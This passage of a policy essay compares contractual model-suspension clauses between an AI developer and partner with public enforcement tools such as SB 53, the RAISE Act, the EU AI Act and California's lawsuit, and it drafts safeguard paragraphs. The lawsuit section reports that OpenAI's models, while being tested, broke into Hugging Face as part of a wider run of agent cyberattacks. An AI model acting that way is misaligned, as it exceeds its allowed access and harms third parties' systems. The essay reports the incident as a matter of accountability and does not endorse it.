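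Ehsan suggests why such a deal might fail. A company that tests a rival's model learns its weaknesses and could use its answers to train a cheaper imitation. A written warning from a rival would also be evidence against a developer that released the model anyway. Elon Musk, who had proposed a similar scheme, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous". The liability would benefit the public by giving the developer a reason to act on the warning, but it also gives the developer's lawyers a reason to keep the company out of the scheme. None of this is evidence of what stopped OpenAI and Anthropic, if anything did.

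The proposed deal was also much less demanding than an access clause. It covered only models already on sale, and the published summaries mention no power to stop a release. If two companies that had already tested each other's models informally could not easily agree on this much, agreeing to withhold models together would be much harder.

Competition law makes such talks riskier. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the chatbot subscribers who sued four developers in September relied almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a government waiver, and Altman had answered that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The subscribers argue that the request for a waiver proves the companies knew they were coordinating, and that the decision to go ahead without one proves intent. If courts accept this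 reasoning, a developer that asks whether cooperation is legal will create evidence against itself.

Even so, OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* later reported that the three planned a standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. D and P could use a test from such a body in Schedule 2. A shared test would help with the trigger, but each developer would still have to decide alone whether to suspend a model.

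### What public authorities can enforce

A public authority can enforce a safety promise without being the developer's customer, and it doesn't lose revenue when the developer withdraws a model. The California Attorney General (2025) combined public enforcement with a contract in October 2025 by signing a memorandum with OpenAI's non-profit parent and conditionally agreeing not to object to the company's restructuring.

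The memorandum confirms that the parent's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chair may not sit on the for-profit company's board. On safety and security matters, that board may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A separate contract gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area.

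The memorandum is much better protected against deletion and secrecy than the Microsoft–OpenAI clause was. OpenAI can't end it without the attorney general's written consent, anyone can read it, and the San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes. The parent must also give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a change in the for-profit company's mission, and it pays for any experts the attorney general needs to review the change.

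The memorandum gives the attorney general no power to halt a release himself, and it is unclear how firmly it protects the committee's authority. One sentence promises that the committee "will continue to have" its authority, but the next requires only advance notice of material changes to it. OpenAI could argue that notice is enough, and the attorney general could answer that removing the committee's power to halt releases would break the promise.

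Microsoft did not sign the memorandum either. The memorandum gives the committee the authority to halt a model, but if OpenAI had promised that model to a partner, OpenAI might owe the partner damages unless their contract had an access clause. The clause would stop the committee's decision from being a breach of contract.

The table compares the clause with public measures in force or due to take effect by January 2027, and with the voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026.

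| Measure | Who can enforce it | What triggers action | Possible sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| D and P's access clause | D and P | A determination about a particular model | Loss of access, or damages for a wrongful suspension |
| OpenAI's memorandum | California's attorney general | OpenAI breaks one of its undertakings | A court order |
| California's SB 53 | California's attorney general | A missing or broken safety framework, an unreported incident or a false statement about risk | Up to $1 million per violation |
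| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | New York's attorney general | A missing report or a false statement | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, enforceable against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | European Commission | A breach of the developer's duties, or serious concern about a systemic risk | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, or an order to restrict or withdraw the model |
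| White House accord | Nobody | Nothing | None |

SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some voluntary promises into legal duties by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not stop it from removing an inconvenient promise. A developer can also put a promise in a separate voluntary policy instead of the framework the law requires.

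The American fines are too small to change D's decision. P pays D $1 million about every two hours, and $3 million in less than seven hours. The laws are more useful because they make developers report serious incidents. California requires a report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and New York will require one within 72 hours.

The European Commission has much stronger powers. If D's turnover were $10 billion, a 3% fine would be $300 million, or about 27 days of P's fees. The Commission can also inspect a model and order its withdrawal from the European market, even if D and P want to keep it running. It gained these powers only recently, so nobody yet knows how quickly or how often it will use them.

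The White House accord is harder to enforce than the clause, because a partner can at least sue if the clause is broken. Trump praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing", CNBC reported. Even so, OpenAI cited its commitments under the accord when it hired its four outside assessors. An unenforceable promise can influence a company that has made it in public, at least while the promise is recent and easy to keep.

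### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. His announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls the suit the first by a state over the cyberattacks. Bonta counted the break-in as one of 80 known incidents.

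California claims that OpenAI broke consumer protection law and created a public nuisance, meaning a danger or obstruction that affects the community at large. Neither claim depends on the memorandum or any other contract. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and surrender profits from the risky ones. That could cost OpenAI far more than the fines under SB 53.

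California's suit against OpenAI concerns a danger that access clauses don't cover, because the models broke in while OpenAI was testing them. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given the flawed environment in which OpenAI chose to test. No court has yet ruled on this. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has since published independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

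Public enforcement has also been slow. Bonta's office opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). California sued about four months after the break-in. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. If that is true, even a state with legal powers can struggle to get information that D's Evaluator would already have.

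### Acting before legislation and across borders

Defenders of access clauses can reply that companies can agree a contract without waiting for a legislature, and the dates support them. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed their clause in 2019, more than six years before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, although no published law required it to choose those particular customers. D could likewise suspend its model within hours, while California took months to sue.

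But an early clause gives no protection if nobody uses it. Microsoft and OpenAI never used theirs, and it covered AGI instead of the dangers that arrived first. Restricted release is better evidence for the defenders, since Anthropic did keep the model from most customers. Governments can also act quickly. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, though Anthropic disputed the evidence for doing so.

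The argument about borders is also partly right. A Californian official may have little power over a company in Singapore that resells D's model, but D can make that company accept its terms before granting access. If the company breaks them, D can take the dispute to arbitration. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, a treaty that requires their courts to enforce most foreign arbitration awards. D can also shut off the service from its own servers without going to a foreign court.

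A contract applies abroad only to the people who sign it. It would not bind a foreign developer that released a similar model, or a spy who opened an account under a false identity. The European Commission, by contrast, can regulate any company that puts a model on the European market, even one that has signed nothing. Defenders can reasonably claim that a contract can control a willing foreign partner, but it can't replace international rules for everyone else.

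### Protecting the invented agreement from its own parties

D and P could add these paragraphs to their invented agreement.

> (32) The Guardian named in Schedule 5, a charity with no financial tie to D or P except under this paragraph, signs this agreement. D and P may not delete or weaken paragraphs 1 to 26 or 32 to 36, or replace this agreement with one that omits them, without the Guardian's written consent. The Guardian may enforce those paragraphs in arbitration. At signature, D and P must each pay $5 million into a fund for the Guardian's costs. (33) Neither company may use money, jobs, shares or any other right to influence a determination, or to reward or punish anyone for one. While a determination is pending, each must send the Guardian a copy of everything it writes to the Decision-Maker. (34) D must publish the paragraphs listed in paragraph 32 within 30 days of signature, any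 amendment to them before it takes effect, and a summary of each determination within seven days. D may leave out prices, trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. (35) D may not lift or avoid a measure because a competitor sells a similar model, unless the Evaluator finds that the measure no longer prevents substantial harm. (36) Nothing in this agreement stops anyone from reporting a danger to a public authority. If an authority orders a stricter measure, D must apply it.

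The Guardian signs the agreement so that nobody has to argue about whether it is an intended beneficiary. The companies pay the Guardian's costs at the start because they might later refuse to fund a claim against themselves. The ban on replacing the agreement matters because D and P could otherwise leave the old text untouched and sign a new contract alongside it.

Paragraph 33 would have covered an offer like Microsoft's in November 2023 only if the offer was meant to influence a determination. P could claim that it simply wanted good engineers. The copies sent to the Guardian would help show what P wanted, but they would not cover phone calls.

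P's lawyers may resist publishing the clause, because it would show customers that their service could stop overnight. Customers have good reason to know this before they build anything important on the model. P's rivals would also learn the clause's terms, but not the price, which is probably what P most wants to hide.

Paragraph 35 stops D from deciding whether to accept the argument about less careful rivals, because D has a financial interest in accepting it. The Evaluator can still accept the argument if a rival's model makes the suspension pointless. D would lose customers while the Evaluator decided, so it might ask for a 14-day deadline, as in paragraph 20.
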